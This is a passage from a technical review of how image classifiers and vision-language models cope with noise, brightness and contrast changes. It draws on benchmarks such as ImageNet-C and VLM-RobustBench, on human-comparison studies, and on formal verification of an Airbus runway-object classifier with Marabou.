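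One can make this a little more rigorous without knowing ResNet-50's error at each severity. Its error on brightened pictures averages 32.2%. If the four milder settings did no harm, leaving the error at 23.9%, the error at the strongest setting would have to be about 65% to produce that average. It can't be higher unless mild brightening helps the network. For Gaussian noise, the error averages 70.9% over the five severities, and the strongest setting presumably does at least average harm. So the strongest noise, with an RMS change of 0.29, causes more errors than the strongest brightening, with an RMS change of 0.41, even on the assumption least favourable to that conclusion.

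The comparison between noise and contrast is less certain. In the evenly spread picture, contrast loss is the larger change up to severity 4 and still does less harm on average. But its size depends on the picture's original contrast. In a flatter picture, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the contrast changes would range from 0.12 to 0.19 and on average be smaller than the noise. RMS change is also a poor measure of how much of the scene remains. At c = 0.05, a picture looks almost uniformly grey, although a program could recover most of it by stretching the contrast.

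### Only brighter, only flatter

ImageNet-C only raises brightness and only lowers contrast, so it doesn't test darker or higher-contrast images. A good brightness score is evidence that a classifier can handle overexposure and strong daylight, but it provides little evidence about performance at dusk.

The experiment by Geng and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence on darkening, because scaling a picture towards black darkens it as well as lowering its contrast. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost about 9 points of accuracy at a factor of 0.25, close to the average loss from ImageNet-C's brightening, and 28 points at 0.1.

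The benchmark also leaves out mild contrast loss. For large pictures, the gentlest setting removes 60% of the contrast, and the two strongest remove 90% and 95%. The average error over these settings is therefore a poor guide to how a classifier handles light haze. The fog corruption is somewhat closer to that case. The code adds a smooth cloud pattern and then rescales the result, which leaves between 25% and 40% of the original contrast if the picture contains a white pixel. ResNet-50's error on fog works out at 54.1%. The same contrast loss without the clouds is probably easier to handle. If so, the two strongest settings raise the 60.6% average error for contrast considerably.

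Gaussian noise has a similar gap at the gentle end, since the mildest setting is σ = 0.08, or about 20 grey levels.

For pictures of up to 32 × 32 pixels, Gaussian noise ranges from 0.04 to 0.10, brightness from +0.05 to +0.3 and contrast from 0.75 down to 0.15. At the highest severity, the brightness change before clipping is three times as large as the noise, compared with 1.3 times for large pictures. A ranking of the three changes on small pictures may therefore not hold for large ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of their paper, notes that results on 32 × 32 pictures don't predict robustness on larger ones.

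### Counting flipped answers

The 2019 paper also introduces ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark for small changes. It measures how often a network changes its answer, whether or not the answer was right. Each test picture becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames, made with one of ten perturbations. These include Gaussian noise, shot noise and brightness, but not contrast.

AlexNet's prediction changes on 23.65% of the Gaussian-noise frames and 4.89% of the brightness frames. The published results for other networks are again ratios to AlexNet's. ResNet-50's ratios are 59% for Gaussian noise and 62% for brightness, which work out to changed predictions on 14.0% and 3.0% of frames.

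Flips are counted differently for noise and brightness, so the almost fivefold gap between these numbers does not show that noise is that much more disruptive. Each noise frame is a separate, slightly noisy copy of the clean picture, and a flip is any change from the network's answer on the clean picture. The brightness frames change step by step, and a flip is any change from the network's answer on the previous frame.

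If a network changes its answer at the second frame of a 31-frame brightness sequence and never changes it back, all 30 altered frames get a different answer from the clean picture, but the benchmark records one flip in 30 steps, or 3.3%. AlexNet's 4.89% corresponds to about one and a half flips per sequence of this length. Depending on when the flips happen and whether the answer changes back, AlexNet could give a different answer than it gave for the clean picture in a few per cent of the brightness frames or in most of them.

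ImageNet-P therefore can't be used to rank noise against brightness, but it does show that ResNet-50 changes its answer on one noisy frame in seven, even though Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the noise as minute.

### From classifiers to vision-language models

AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet-50 from 2015. Later image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use, have often been trained on far more pictures and may be more tolerant of noise. In the SwordBench test mentioned earlier, Gaussian noise did not visibly lower CLIP's accuracy until severity 3, which suggests that noise at σ = 0.12 did little harm to its accuracy.

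Many current systems combine such an encoder with a language model. These vision-language models write answers to questions about a picture instead of only classifying it. Their answers can be much less accurate than a classifier trained on the output of their image encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, LLaVA-NEXT, on photographs of dog breeds. A linear classifier trained on its encoder's output named the breed correctly 90.4% of the time, but the model's own written answers, chosen from a list of options, were right only 31.0% of the time. A vision-language model that fails on a noisy picture may therefore have failed in the language part.

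*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available vision-language models on 49 kinds of image alteration. It applied 42 of these at three strengths and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, in only one form. The main results cover nine models that answer directly, without writing out their reasoning. The more picture-dependent of its two tests was a sample of 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of picture understanding. The nine models averaged 88% correct with clean pictures and about 41% with no picture, so damaging the picture should lower accuracy by at most about 47 percentage points.

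The table gives the average loss over the nine models for some of the alterations. Several of these averages combine the published figures for individual models or model families.

| Alteration | Strength | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlarging the picture) | strongest | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion | strongest | 25.3 |
| Zoom blur | strongest | 11.7 |
| Vertical flip | one form only | 10.3 |
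| Colour inversion | one form only | 10.1 |
| Shot noise | strongest | 8.5 |
| Glass blur | mildest | 8.1 |
| Darkening | strongest | 1.6 |

In VLM-RobustBench, spatial distortions harm the models most and noise harms them much less, partly because of the strengths chosen. Its Gaussian noise stops at σ = 0.10, between the two mildest settings of ImageNet-C. At VLM-RobustBench's mildest setting, σ = 0.02, the models did very slightly better than on clean pictures. Saxena and colleagues report that the models often handle noise well, but this is partly because the noise was weak.

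Their shot noise is a harsher test. If their scale constant means the same as k in ImageNet-C, their strongest setting matches ImageNet-C's severity 4 and gives a mid-grey pixel a standard deviation of 0.32. The damage varied a lot between model families. Google's Gemma model lost 12.9 points, the InternVL models 12.4, the Molmo models 5.6 and the Qwen models 5.1.

Darkening did less harm than shot noise, although it was the larger change. The strongest setting multiplies brightness by 0.1, which takes a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to 0.05. In this report's terms, that is contrast scaling towards black. The published figures for darkening don't quite agree. The average loss over the nine models is given as 1.6 points, but a separate table gives the three Qwen models a loss of 4.0 points, even though only 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong. Across all nine models, 4.2% of answers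 changed from right to wrong, so the average loss can be at most 4.2 points, which is half the loss from shot noise.

That loss is also far smaller than the 28 points that Geng and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 lost at the same factor. The two losses aren't directly comparable, because choosing among a few written options is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that these newer systems handle dark pictures much better.

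VLM-RobustBench both raises and lowers brightness and contrast, which ImageNet-C does not. Neither higher nor lower contrast is among the five most harmful changes for any of the nine models on MMBench at any strength, including the strongest settings, which multiply contrast by 0.1 and by 3. At the strongest setting, the fifth most harmful change lowered the largest Qwen model's score by 5.7 points, so neither contrast change lowered it by more.

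Saxena and colleagues suggest that the spatial distortions do so much damage because most of these models use a vision transformer as their image encoder, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes each patch as a unit. Stretching or resampling disturbs the contents of the patches, while brightness, noise and compression leave the layout intact. They did not test this hypothesis by, for example, comparing encoders with and without patches.

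The hypothesis doesn't explain all of their results. Colour inversion leaves every pixel in place but lowers the score by 10.1 points. Solarising, which inverts only the pixels above a certain brightness, lowers it by 5.6 points even at its mildest. Both turn some pixels from lighter than their neighbours to darker, which neither a brightness shift nor a positive contrast factor can do. Inversion is contrast scaling about mid-grey with a factor of −1. Perhaps the models tolerate changes of tone as long as the order of pixels from dark to light stays the same. Some of the loss may not be a failure of vision, because inverting a picture changes the right answer to a question about an object's colour, just as flipping it changes the right answer to a question about position.

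Glass blur did more harm at its mildest setting than at its strongest. The InternVL models lost 9.8 points at the mildest setting, 8.3 at the middle one and 7.1 at the strongest. The method used in ImageNet-C may explain this, as it smooths the picture slightly, swaps pixels with randomly chosen nearby ones, and smooths again. If VLM-RobustBench uses the same method and mainly increases the smoothing at stronger settings, the mildest setting leaves the most grain and is therefore partly a test of noise.

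On MMBench, a stronger setting did less harm than a weaker one at some point in 30.2% of the combinations of model and alteration. Many of these reversals are probably due to chance, since one percentage point is only about nine questions. But they are another reason not to assume that a model that passes at one strength also passes at every lower one.

The losses were mostly smaller on the second test, which used 532 questions from MMMU-Pro that require specialist knowledge and reasoning. Seeing the pictures also helped less on this test, raising the models' scores by only 12 points on average. The smallest Qwen model was about half a point more accurate on altered pictures than on clean ones, averaged over all 133 settings. A steady score on such a test is weak evidence of robust vision, because a model that hardly uses the pictures will score about the same when they are noisy.

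## Comparisons with human vision

When a network misreads a noisy photograph, the network may be at fault, or the noise may have destroyed the information anyone would need to recognise the object. Testing people on the same photograph helps to separate these explanations, because if they can still name the object, the network's failure can't be blamed on missing information. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) gives this as the reason for testing people and networks on the same pictures.

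Researchers can also use human accuracy to match the strengths of different types of image change. They can find the amounts of noise and contrast loss that lower human accuracy equally, then compare how much each lowers a network's accuracy.

The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a picture that people fail to recognize may still contain the information in a form human eyes can't use. For example, software can stretch the contrast of a photograph that has only 5% of its contrast left.

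### Noise and blur in opposite order

Dodge and Karam used photographs of ten dog breeds from ImageNet. They recruited 15 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and excluded one who named only 8% of the clean photographs correctly. Participants could look for as long as they liked and call up example photographs of each breed. The Gaussian noise went up to a standard deviation of 200 grey levels, because people in a pilot test still did well at 100. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, 100 grey levels is σ = 0.39, slightly above ImageNet-C's strongest setting.

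People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while three networks lost it faster under noise. Both groups were tested on the same pictures, so the choice of distortion strengths can't explain this difference. Further training on noisy or blurred pictures improved the networks' accuracy, but it remained well below people's.

The scoring may have favoured people over networks. Each picture first appeared at its strongest distortion, and a correct answer there also counted for all the milder versions. Someone who guesses at random among ten breeds at each of five levels has a 41% chance of at least one correct answer, which earns credit at the mildest level. A network that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra tries, and under heavy distortion the networks without the extra training assigned most pictures to one or two breeds.

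This advantage can't explain the main result of a follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017). Eight people in a laboratory saw each picture for 100 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes, and chose among eight easy categories such as flamingo and leopard. Networks trained on distorted pictures came close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion but fell behind at the strongest level, where everyone had only one try. Dodge and Karam suspect that harder categories would widen the gap, because colour alone may identify some of these animals.

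### People tolerate several times as much noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran twelve experiments with 82,880 trials. Each experiment tested a different kind of distortion on three to six observers. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. The observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The short display was meant to make the comparison fair, because the networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas the brain can feed later results back to earlier stages. The researchers converted each network's output to the same 16 categories by adding up the probabilities of the ImageNet categories that belong to each one.

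People did better than all three networks tested (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet), by a large margin under noise and a small one at low contrast. An earlier version of the work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), gives figures for a slightly different set of networks. These experiments use uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount between −w and w, with every amount equally likely.

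| | People | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without noise | 80.5% | 70.0% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
| Accuracy at w = 0.1 | 75.1% | 19.3% | 34.0% | 44.0% |
| w at which accuracy is about 46% | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| w at which accuracy is about 17% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

At equal accuracy, people withstood three to six times as much noise as the networks.

The noise was more severe than its width suggests. Geirhos and colleagues first turned the pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30%, so that moderate noise would not push pixels past black or white. At w = 0.1 the root-mean-square change is 0.058, but stretching the picture back to full contrast would raise it to 0.19, about the same as severity 3 in ImageNet-C. The experiment therefore tests noise together with contrast loss, which is present even in the row without noise.

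In the contrast experiment, people, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 all started with accuracies between 91% and 94%, and AlexNet started at 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 was still right 17.5% of the time, while people and the other two networks were down to the 6.25% expected from guessing. However, noise that lowered human accuracy by 5 points lowered VGG-16's by 46 points. For VGG-16 at least, noise is therefore a greater threat than low contrast, even relative to human accuracy.

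File compression affected the contrast results because Geirhos and colleagues had saved the images as JPEGs, which discard faint detail. When they repeated the experiment with a lossless format, the networks improved on average, and three retested observers gained 2.7 points.

The networks also came to favour a single answer, while people continued to spread theirs over all the categories. At w = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, although only one picture in 16 showed a bottle. VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. Low confidence would not have reliably signalled these failures, because in the 2018 experiments all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher noise levels.

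Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks may treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. For contrast, they point to contrast gain control, a known mechanism in human vision that adjusts the eye's response to the average contrast nearby and resembles the normalisation that makes a network insensitive to contrast. They did not test either explanation.

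### Training on one noise does not prepare a network for another

The 2018 experiments also included training ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion far outperformed people on that distortion, so the architecture can cope with heavy noise. But a network trained on impulse noise did little better than guessing on uniform noise, and vice versa.

Training on more types of distortion didn't make networks robust to noise they hadn't seen. Two networks were each trained on eight distortions, with either uniform or impulse noise left out. They scored between 11% and 14% on the omitted noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

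The contrast reduction may have made uniform and impulse noise easier to learn separately. At 30% contrast, every original pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so a pure black or white pixel must be impulse noise. A network could learn to ignore such pixels, but this would not help with uniform noise, which shifts nearly every pixel a little. Geirhos and colleagues did not check for this shortcut. They also had no human data on impulse noise and relied on an informal comparison to conclude that people would handle both kinds about equally well.

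A network's good performance on one kind of noise is weak evidence that it will handle another well, especially if it was trained on the first.

### Larger training sets closed most of the accuracy gap

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 observers on 17 sets of altered pictures in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). The best networks matched or beat people on most sets, including uniform noise and low contrast. The amount of training data had the largest effect. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did far better than those trained on ImageNet's roughly one million. A vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures was more accurate than people on average over the 17 sets.

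Other changes in training helped less or did harm. Training networks to resist worst-case noise made them more susceptible to random distortions, and stronger training of this kind increased the effect. Of eight networks trained without labels, three did especially well on uniform noise and low contrast. Ordinary networks trained on the same altered pictures did equally well, so the three networks' advantage came from the alterations.

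Equal accuracy does not mean that networks and people fail on the same pictures. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A person and a network agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pictures by chance. The formula therefore gives 0 for 90.5% agreement and 1 for complete agreement. On the noise and contrast sets, the more accurate networks' errors were no more human-like than those of the less accurate ones. An engineer therefore can't predict which pictures such a network will get wrong by checking which ones look difficult to people.

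Some of the progress may come from training on similar images. Geirhos and colleagues think that CLIP's training set of 400 million captioned pictures probably included many grey or low-contrast ones. *LAION-C* (2025) reduces this problem by testing models on unusual synthetic distortions meant to be new to them. The best models matched or slightly exceeded people overall, and models were typically more accurate than people on changes of luminance (light intensity).

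Large-scale training doesn't protect every model, however. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model called ALIGN had the best accuracy on clean pictures in a people-recognition task, but its accuracy fell almost to chance under minimal noise. Stronger brightness and contrast changes also hurt it badly, while CLIP lost only a little. Shen and colleagues tested 14 corruptions over their whole visibility scale and found that people's lead over networks was larger than earlier tests had indicated. The results differ partly because the earlier tests covered fewer strengths, and a network can match people at the tested strengths but still fall behind between or beyond them.

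### From human tolerance to a requirement

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose a rule that engineers can test: if a change to an image does not affect human recognition, it should not affect the network's either. They measure visible change as 1 − VIF, the scale from 0 to 1 that Shen and colleagues also use.

To find where human recognition begins to suffer, one study showed pictures for 200 milliseconds each to about 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk and asked whether each picture contained a car. For each of eight alterations, the researchers prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, covering the whole scale of visible change, and collected five answers per picture. They sorted the pairs by visible change, divided the scale into intervals and smoothed the results. The accuracy threshold is the point at which people become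 significantly less accurate than on the originals. The agreement threshold is the point at which their answers stop matching those given for the originals. No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so the agreement threshold compares answers from different people.

| Change | Accuracy, ImageNet | Agreement, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
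| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories. A worked example in the same paper has slightly different thresholds for brightness on ImageNet, 0.80 and 0.86.

On ImageNet, people's accuracy held up until noise had removed about 90% of the visual information, as estimated by VIF, while contrast loss affected accuracy sooner. The agreement threshold of 0.28 for contrast is probably unreliable, because its baseline comes from the least altered 5% of pairs, about 50 pictures, and the corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is three times as high.

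The thresholds also depend on the number of answers. Suppose people get 95% of the originals right. With 100 answers in an interval, a fall to 91% is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but with 1,000 answers a fall to 93% is. A smaller study will therefore tend to find a higher threshold, so the network has to meet a stricter standard.

Hu and colleagues compared the ranges people tolerate with those in ImageNet-C. The benchmark's brightness changes exceed what people tolerate, but its Gaussian noise stays within that limit. People may therefore make some of the same errors as a network on brightened pictures. That doesn't explain the network's larger losses of accuracy on noise, at least for a judgement as simple as whether a picture contains a car.

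The choice of range can change whether brightness or contrast changes cause more errors. On the small-picture version of the benchmark, a standard network's car-recognition error rate was 1.4% under contrast changes and 0.7% under brightness changes. On pictures sampled from the ranges that humans tolerate, the rates were 1.9% for contrast and 3.1% for brightness.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise, and the statistical margin was about one percentage point. To pass, it would have had to be about one point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which it could not be because its accuracy on clean pictures was already within half a point of 100%.

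These small losses may also hide serious failures. The 13,000 car pictures available for the human experiment suggest that about ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are cars. If the test pictures came evenly from all the categories, a program that always answered "not a car" would score 99%. A loss of 0.45 points could then mean that noise made the network miss almost half of the cars.

An earlier proposal from the same group, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, used a formula in place of human participants. Hu, Salay and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.001 to a street scene. YOLOv4, a program that locates and labels objects, then labelled a sign as a traffic light, but it also detected a car it had missed before. The formula rated noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a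 standard deviation of 0.26, the same as severity 4 in ImageNet-C. Noise at that level is plainly visible, which is a good reason to use human participants instead.

### When people are a poor standard

Short viewing times probably lead experiments to underestimate human performance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that observers might do better with more than 200 milliseconds, so a network that outperforms them in the laboratory could still do worse than people who have longer to look.

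Noise that leaves a dog recognisable as a dog may hide its breed. A noise tolerance measured by asking people to judge a coarse category, such as "car or not", is therefore too generous for a task that requires the model of the car. Hu and colleagues say that researchers must collect new human data for each task and type of picture.

There is less evidence on brightness than on noise. Neither Dodge and Karam nor Geirhos and colleagues tested brightness shifts in these experiments. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues left out the 5% of pictures with the most unusual average brightness, because observers adapt to the brightness of the screen.

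How researchers select the pictures also matters. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment that shrank or blurred pictures until most people could no longer recognise them. At that point, human accuracy dropped by 0.71 (on a scale of 0 to 1) between one version and the next, while the algorithms' accuracy dropped by only 0.14. When researchers instead selected pictures based on where a network failed, the network's accuracy dropped more than people's. A requirement based on human tolerance has a similar bias, because it stops at the point where people begin to fail and so can't show whether the network would still work beyond it.

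For some tasks, human limits are too low a standard. At 1% contrast, an ordinary image file has only about three grey levels left, and VGG-16 could still extract some information from them when people could not. If a network's job is to find faint marks that inspectors miss, judging it by human limits would mean accepting its failure to find those marks.

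## A formal proof on one classifier: Airbus's runway objects

Benchmarks and experiments with people test samples of altered pictures, so they can miss a harmful change. A verifier can rule out failures across a whole range of changes. In a peer-reviewed paper for the 2024 Digital Avionics Systems Conference, Elboher and colleagues used one to check an Airbus prototype against changes in noise, brightness and contrast, with the same network, pictures and definition of failure for all three.

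The pictures come from an Airbus project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing that ended in 2020. Airbus recorded video on 400 flights over two years. While taxiing, pilots have to keep track of the flight plan, the aircraft and anything on the tarmac, and Airbus is testing classifiers that could help by identifying objects there. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft, expects verification to become one way of showing that such networks meet its rules, but notes that current methods handle only limited networks and questions.

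Elboher and colleagues took greyscale pictures of 224 × 224 pixels from the taxiing videos, each centred on one object, and shrank them to 32 × 32. The network sorts them into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative" (no object). It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%) correctly. Airbus does not intend to use this version in its products.

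The verifier, Marabou, takes a correctly classified picture and a set of allowed changes, and searches for a changed picture that the network classifies differently. Each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once every neuron is fixed to one of these two behaviours, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to search. With 8,000 neurons there are far too many combinations to try one by one, so Marabou rules out most of them by computing limits on each neuron's input. When those limits aren't enough, it splits the problem into cases. If it checks every case without finding a misclassified picture, it has proved that none of the allowed changes alters the picture's class.

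### One extra layer for brightness and contrast

Verifiers usually take problems in which each input has its own lower and upper limit. Worst-case noise has this form because each of the 1,024 pixels can change independently by up to ε, but a brightness shift doesn't because all the pixels have to change together.

Elboher and colleagues solve this by adding a layer in front of the network. The layer takes the 1,024 original pixels and one extra input, b, which it adds to every pixel. The original pixels stay fixed while b may take any value from −β to β. For the row of four pixels used earlier, the network would receive 0.1 + b, 0.4 + b, 0.6 + b and 0.9 + b. If the original pixels may also vary by up to ε, the same layer covers noise and brightness together.

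For contrast, the new layer has a single input, the factor c. The layer multiplies c by a weight for each pixel, the pixel's value minus the grey level μ, and then adds μ. With μ = 0.2585, a pixel of 0.9 has a weight of 0.6415, so c = 0.5 turns it into 0.2585 + 0.5 × 0.6415 = 0.579. Because the weights depend on the picture, each picture needs its own version of the network. An earlier paper, *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019), used an inserted layer for brightness, contrast, colour changes and rotation.

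Elboher and colleagues could not combine noise with contrast in this way. If n is the noise on a pixel, scaling the noisy pixel gives

μ + c(x + n − μ)

which contains c × n, a product of two unknowns. Verifiers such as Marabou generally support only linear operations on unknowns.

The product disappears if the noise is added after the scaling. The pixel is then μ + c(x − μ) + n, which is linear in c and n because x is a known number. This order is also more realistic for haze or flat light, which lower the contrast before the sensor adds noise. Brightness and contrast can be combined just as easily, as μ + c(x − μ) + b, with only two unknowns for the whole picture. The only combination Elboher and colleagues tested was noise with brightness.

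### How the search skips most of the grid

Checking every combination of noise and brightness for every picture would take a long time, so Elboher and colleagues reuse results. A proof for one range also holds for all smaller ranges within it, and a counterexample found in one range also applies to all larger ranges that contain it.

Their worked example combines four noise limits with five brightness limits, giving 20 combinations. The search starts with the largest noise limit and the smallest brightness limit. After a proof, it moves to the next larger brightness limit, because the proof also covers all lower noise limits at the same brightness limit. After a counterexample, it moves to the next lower noise limit, because the same picture is also a counterexample for all larger brightness limits at the same noise limit. The table follows their example for the first four queries and assumes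 plausible results for the rest. The numbers give the order of the queries, and the results in unnumbered cells follow from those queries.

| Noise limit | Brightness 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | proof (1) | proof (2) | counterexample (3) | counterexample | counterexample |
| 0.3 | proof | proof | counterexample (4) | counterexample | counterexample |
| 0.2 | proof | proof | proof (5) | counterexample (6) | counterexample |
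| 0.1 | proof | proof | proof | proof | proof (7) |

The first three queries settle 11 of the 20 cells, and seven settle them all. The search only has to follow the boundary between proofs and counterexamples, so the number of queries grows with the length of the grid's sides instead of its area. This efficiency drops when a query is undecided, because it settles only its own cell. The algorithm then searches the lower noise limits at that brightness separately before moving on.

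In the real experiment, the noise limits were 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and the brightness limits ran from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Elboher and colleagues used Marabou to answer 13,231 queries and deduced the other 59% of the results.

Contrast has a single parameter, γ, which allows factors from 1 − γ to 1 + γ, so a binary search is enough. In the search shown in the appendix, all 1,145 pictures were first tested at γ = 0.5. The 839 with a proof there were then tested at 0.7, and the 306 with a counterexample at 0.2. On average, the search took 3.4 queries per picture instead of nine, or 62% fewer.

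### Three-quarters of the pictures against one in forty

At a parameter of 0.1, Marabou found counterexamples for 829 of 1,097 pictures under worst-case noise, 24 of 1,097 under brightness shifts and 42 of 1,145 under contrast scaling. The totals differ because Elboher and colleagues left out of the noise and brightness results 48 pictures whose analysis exceeded the 80-hour limit.

The table gives the share of pictures with a counterexample when only one family of changes is allowed.

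| Parameter | Worst-case noise | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.1 | 75.6% | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 99.1% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| 0.3 | not tested | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.4 | not tested | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| 0.5 | not tested | 12.7% | 26.7% |
| 0.7 | not tested | not tested | 57.1% |
| 0.9 | not tested | not tested | 78.7% |

Counterexamples existed for 139 of 1,097 pictures at brightness 0.5, 306 of 1,145 at contrast 0.5, and 901 of 1,145 at contrast 0.9.

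These shares all exclude the 197 pictures (14.7% of the test set) that the network gets wrong without any change. These mistakes are more common than failures under any brightness shift up to 0.5.

The rise at the end of the contrast column is partly unavoidable. At c = 0, every picture becomes the same plain grey. The network can give that grey only one class, so pictures of the other three classes must fail before c reaches 0. A range of 0.9 goes down to c = 0.1, which is close to that point. The 241 pictures that withstood this range may mostly belong to the class that the network gives to plain grey, but Elboher and colleagues don't break the results down by class. They also don't say how many failures came from lower contrast and how many from higher.

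Elboher and colleagues describe the network as similarly robust to brightness and contrast. Their results fit that description at a parameter of 0.1 but less well at 0.5, where contrast produces counterexamples for twice the share of pictures. Comparing the two at equal parameters also understates the threat from contrast, because a contrast parameter of 0.4 moves no pixel by more than 0.30, while a brightness shift of 0.3 can move every pixel by that much. At these settings, contrast produces counterexamples for 17.7% of the pictures and brightness for 7.7%, which would rise to only 11.5% if all 48 missing pictures failed under brightness. Contrast is therefore the greater threat to this network, at least when the two are compared by their largest pixel change.

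### Half of the mildest noise queries stayed open

Marabou settled every query on brightness alone and all but five on contrast. For noise, it often reached no answer.

| Noise limit | Counterexample | Proof | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 325 | 235 | 537 |
| 0.1 | 829 | 14 | 254 |
| 0.15 | 1,036 | 4 | 57 |
| 0.2 | 1,087 | 2 | 8 |

At 0.05, 49% of the pictures are undecided, so the true share that withstands this noise could be anywhere from 21% to 70%. At 0.1, the range is 1% to 24%, so even the highest possible share is well below the 98% for brightness.

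The number of unknowns probably explains the difference. With brightness or contrast, only one number varies, and many neurons behave the same way over its whole range. With noise, 1,024 numbers vary independently, which leaves many more cases to check. The running times fit this explanation. Proofs for brightness alone averaged between 70 and 84 seconds, while proofs for noise of 0.1 took about 31 minutes. Each query had a limit of six and a quarter hours.

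Marabou found counterexamples for noise alone in less than a minute on average. Perhaps many of the undecided pictures are therefore robust, since Marabou would have found an easy counterexample quickly. But the average covers only the counterexamples it found, and some combinations of noise and brightness took over 20 minutes on average.

The five undecided contrast queries probably ended in program errors, which the algorithm also records as undecided. Elboher and colleagues say that no contrast query timed out, and these five ran for an average of about a minute at most, far below the limit.

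The appendix entry for noise of 0.05 combined with brightness of 0.5 can't be right. It lists 1,093 counterexamples and 52 proofs, a total of 1,145, but the table covers only 1,097 pictures. Since 1,145 is the number of pictures before the 48 dropped out, someone may have counted every picture without a proof as a counterexample. The neighbouring entries imply that the true number of counterexamples is between 533 and 1,045. The results for single families don't depend on this entry.

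The appendix also lists one proof for noise of 0.2 with brightness of 0.1, but two for the same noise with brightness of 0.2. A proof for the larger brightness range also covers the smaller one, so the first count should be at least two. Marabou may have failed on the easier query and succeeded on the harder one, and the algorithm would not then have corrected the first result.

### Noise and brightness together

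The combined queries show most directly how much it matters that noise can change each pixel independently. With noise of 0.05, 325 pictures had a counterexample. When all pixels could also shift together by up to 0.1, the count rose to 371. When each pixel could instead shift separately by up to a further 0.1, which is the same as noise of 0.15, the count rose from 325 to 1,036. No pixel changes by more than 0.15 in either case.

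Without noise, a brightness range of 0.5 still leaves proofs for 87% of the pictures. With noise of 0.05, the same range cuts the number of proofs from 235 to 52. Elboher and colleagues write in the appendix that brightness has only a minor effect on the answers, which holds without noise but is misleading at that noise level.

Brightness and noise together can also cause failures in pictures where Marabou found none from either change alone. It found counterexamples for 109 pictures with brightness of 0.4 and for 325 with noise of 0.05, so at most 434 pictures failed under one change alone. With both changes combined, it found counterexamples for 533. At least 99 pictures therefore had a counterexample that Marabou found only with the combination, although it may have missed a noise counterexample for some of them. An engineer who tests brightness and noise separately could overlook such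 cases.

### How much of the ranking was certain in advance

As shown earlier, worst-case noise includes every brightness shift at the same parameter. It also includes every contrast change, since with μ = 0.2585 a contrast parameter of γ changes no pixel by more than 0.75γ. At equal parameters, noise must therefore cause at least as many failures as brightness or contrast on any network.

Noise of 0.05 produced counterexamples for 325 pictures, more than twice as many as brightness of 0.5. Containment doesn't guarantee this gap, because most of those brightness shifts are too large to fall within the noise set. When each change is strong enough to make about one picture in eight fail, the brightness change is at least ten times as large as the worst-case noise.

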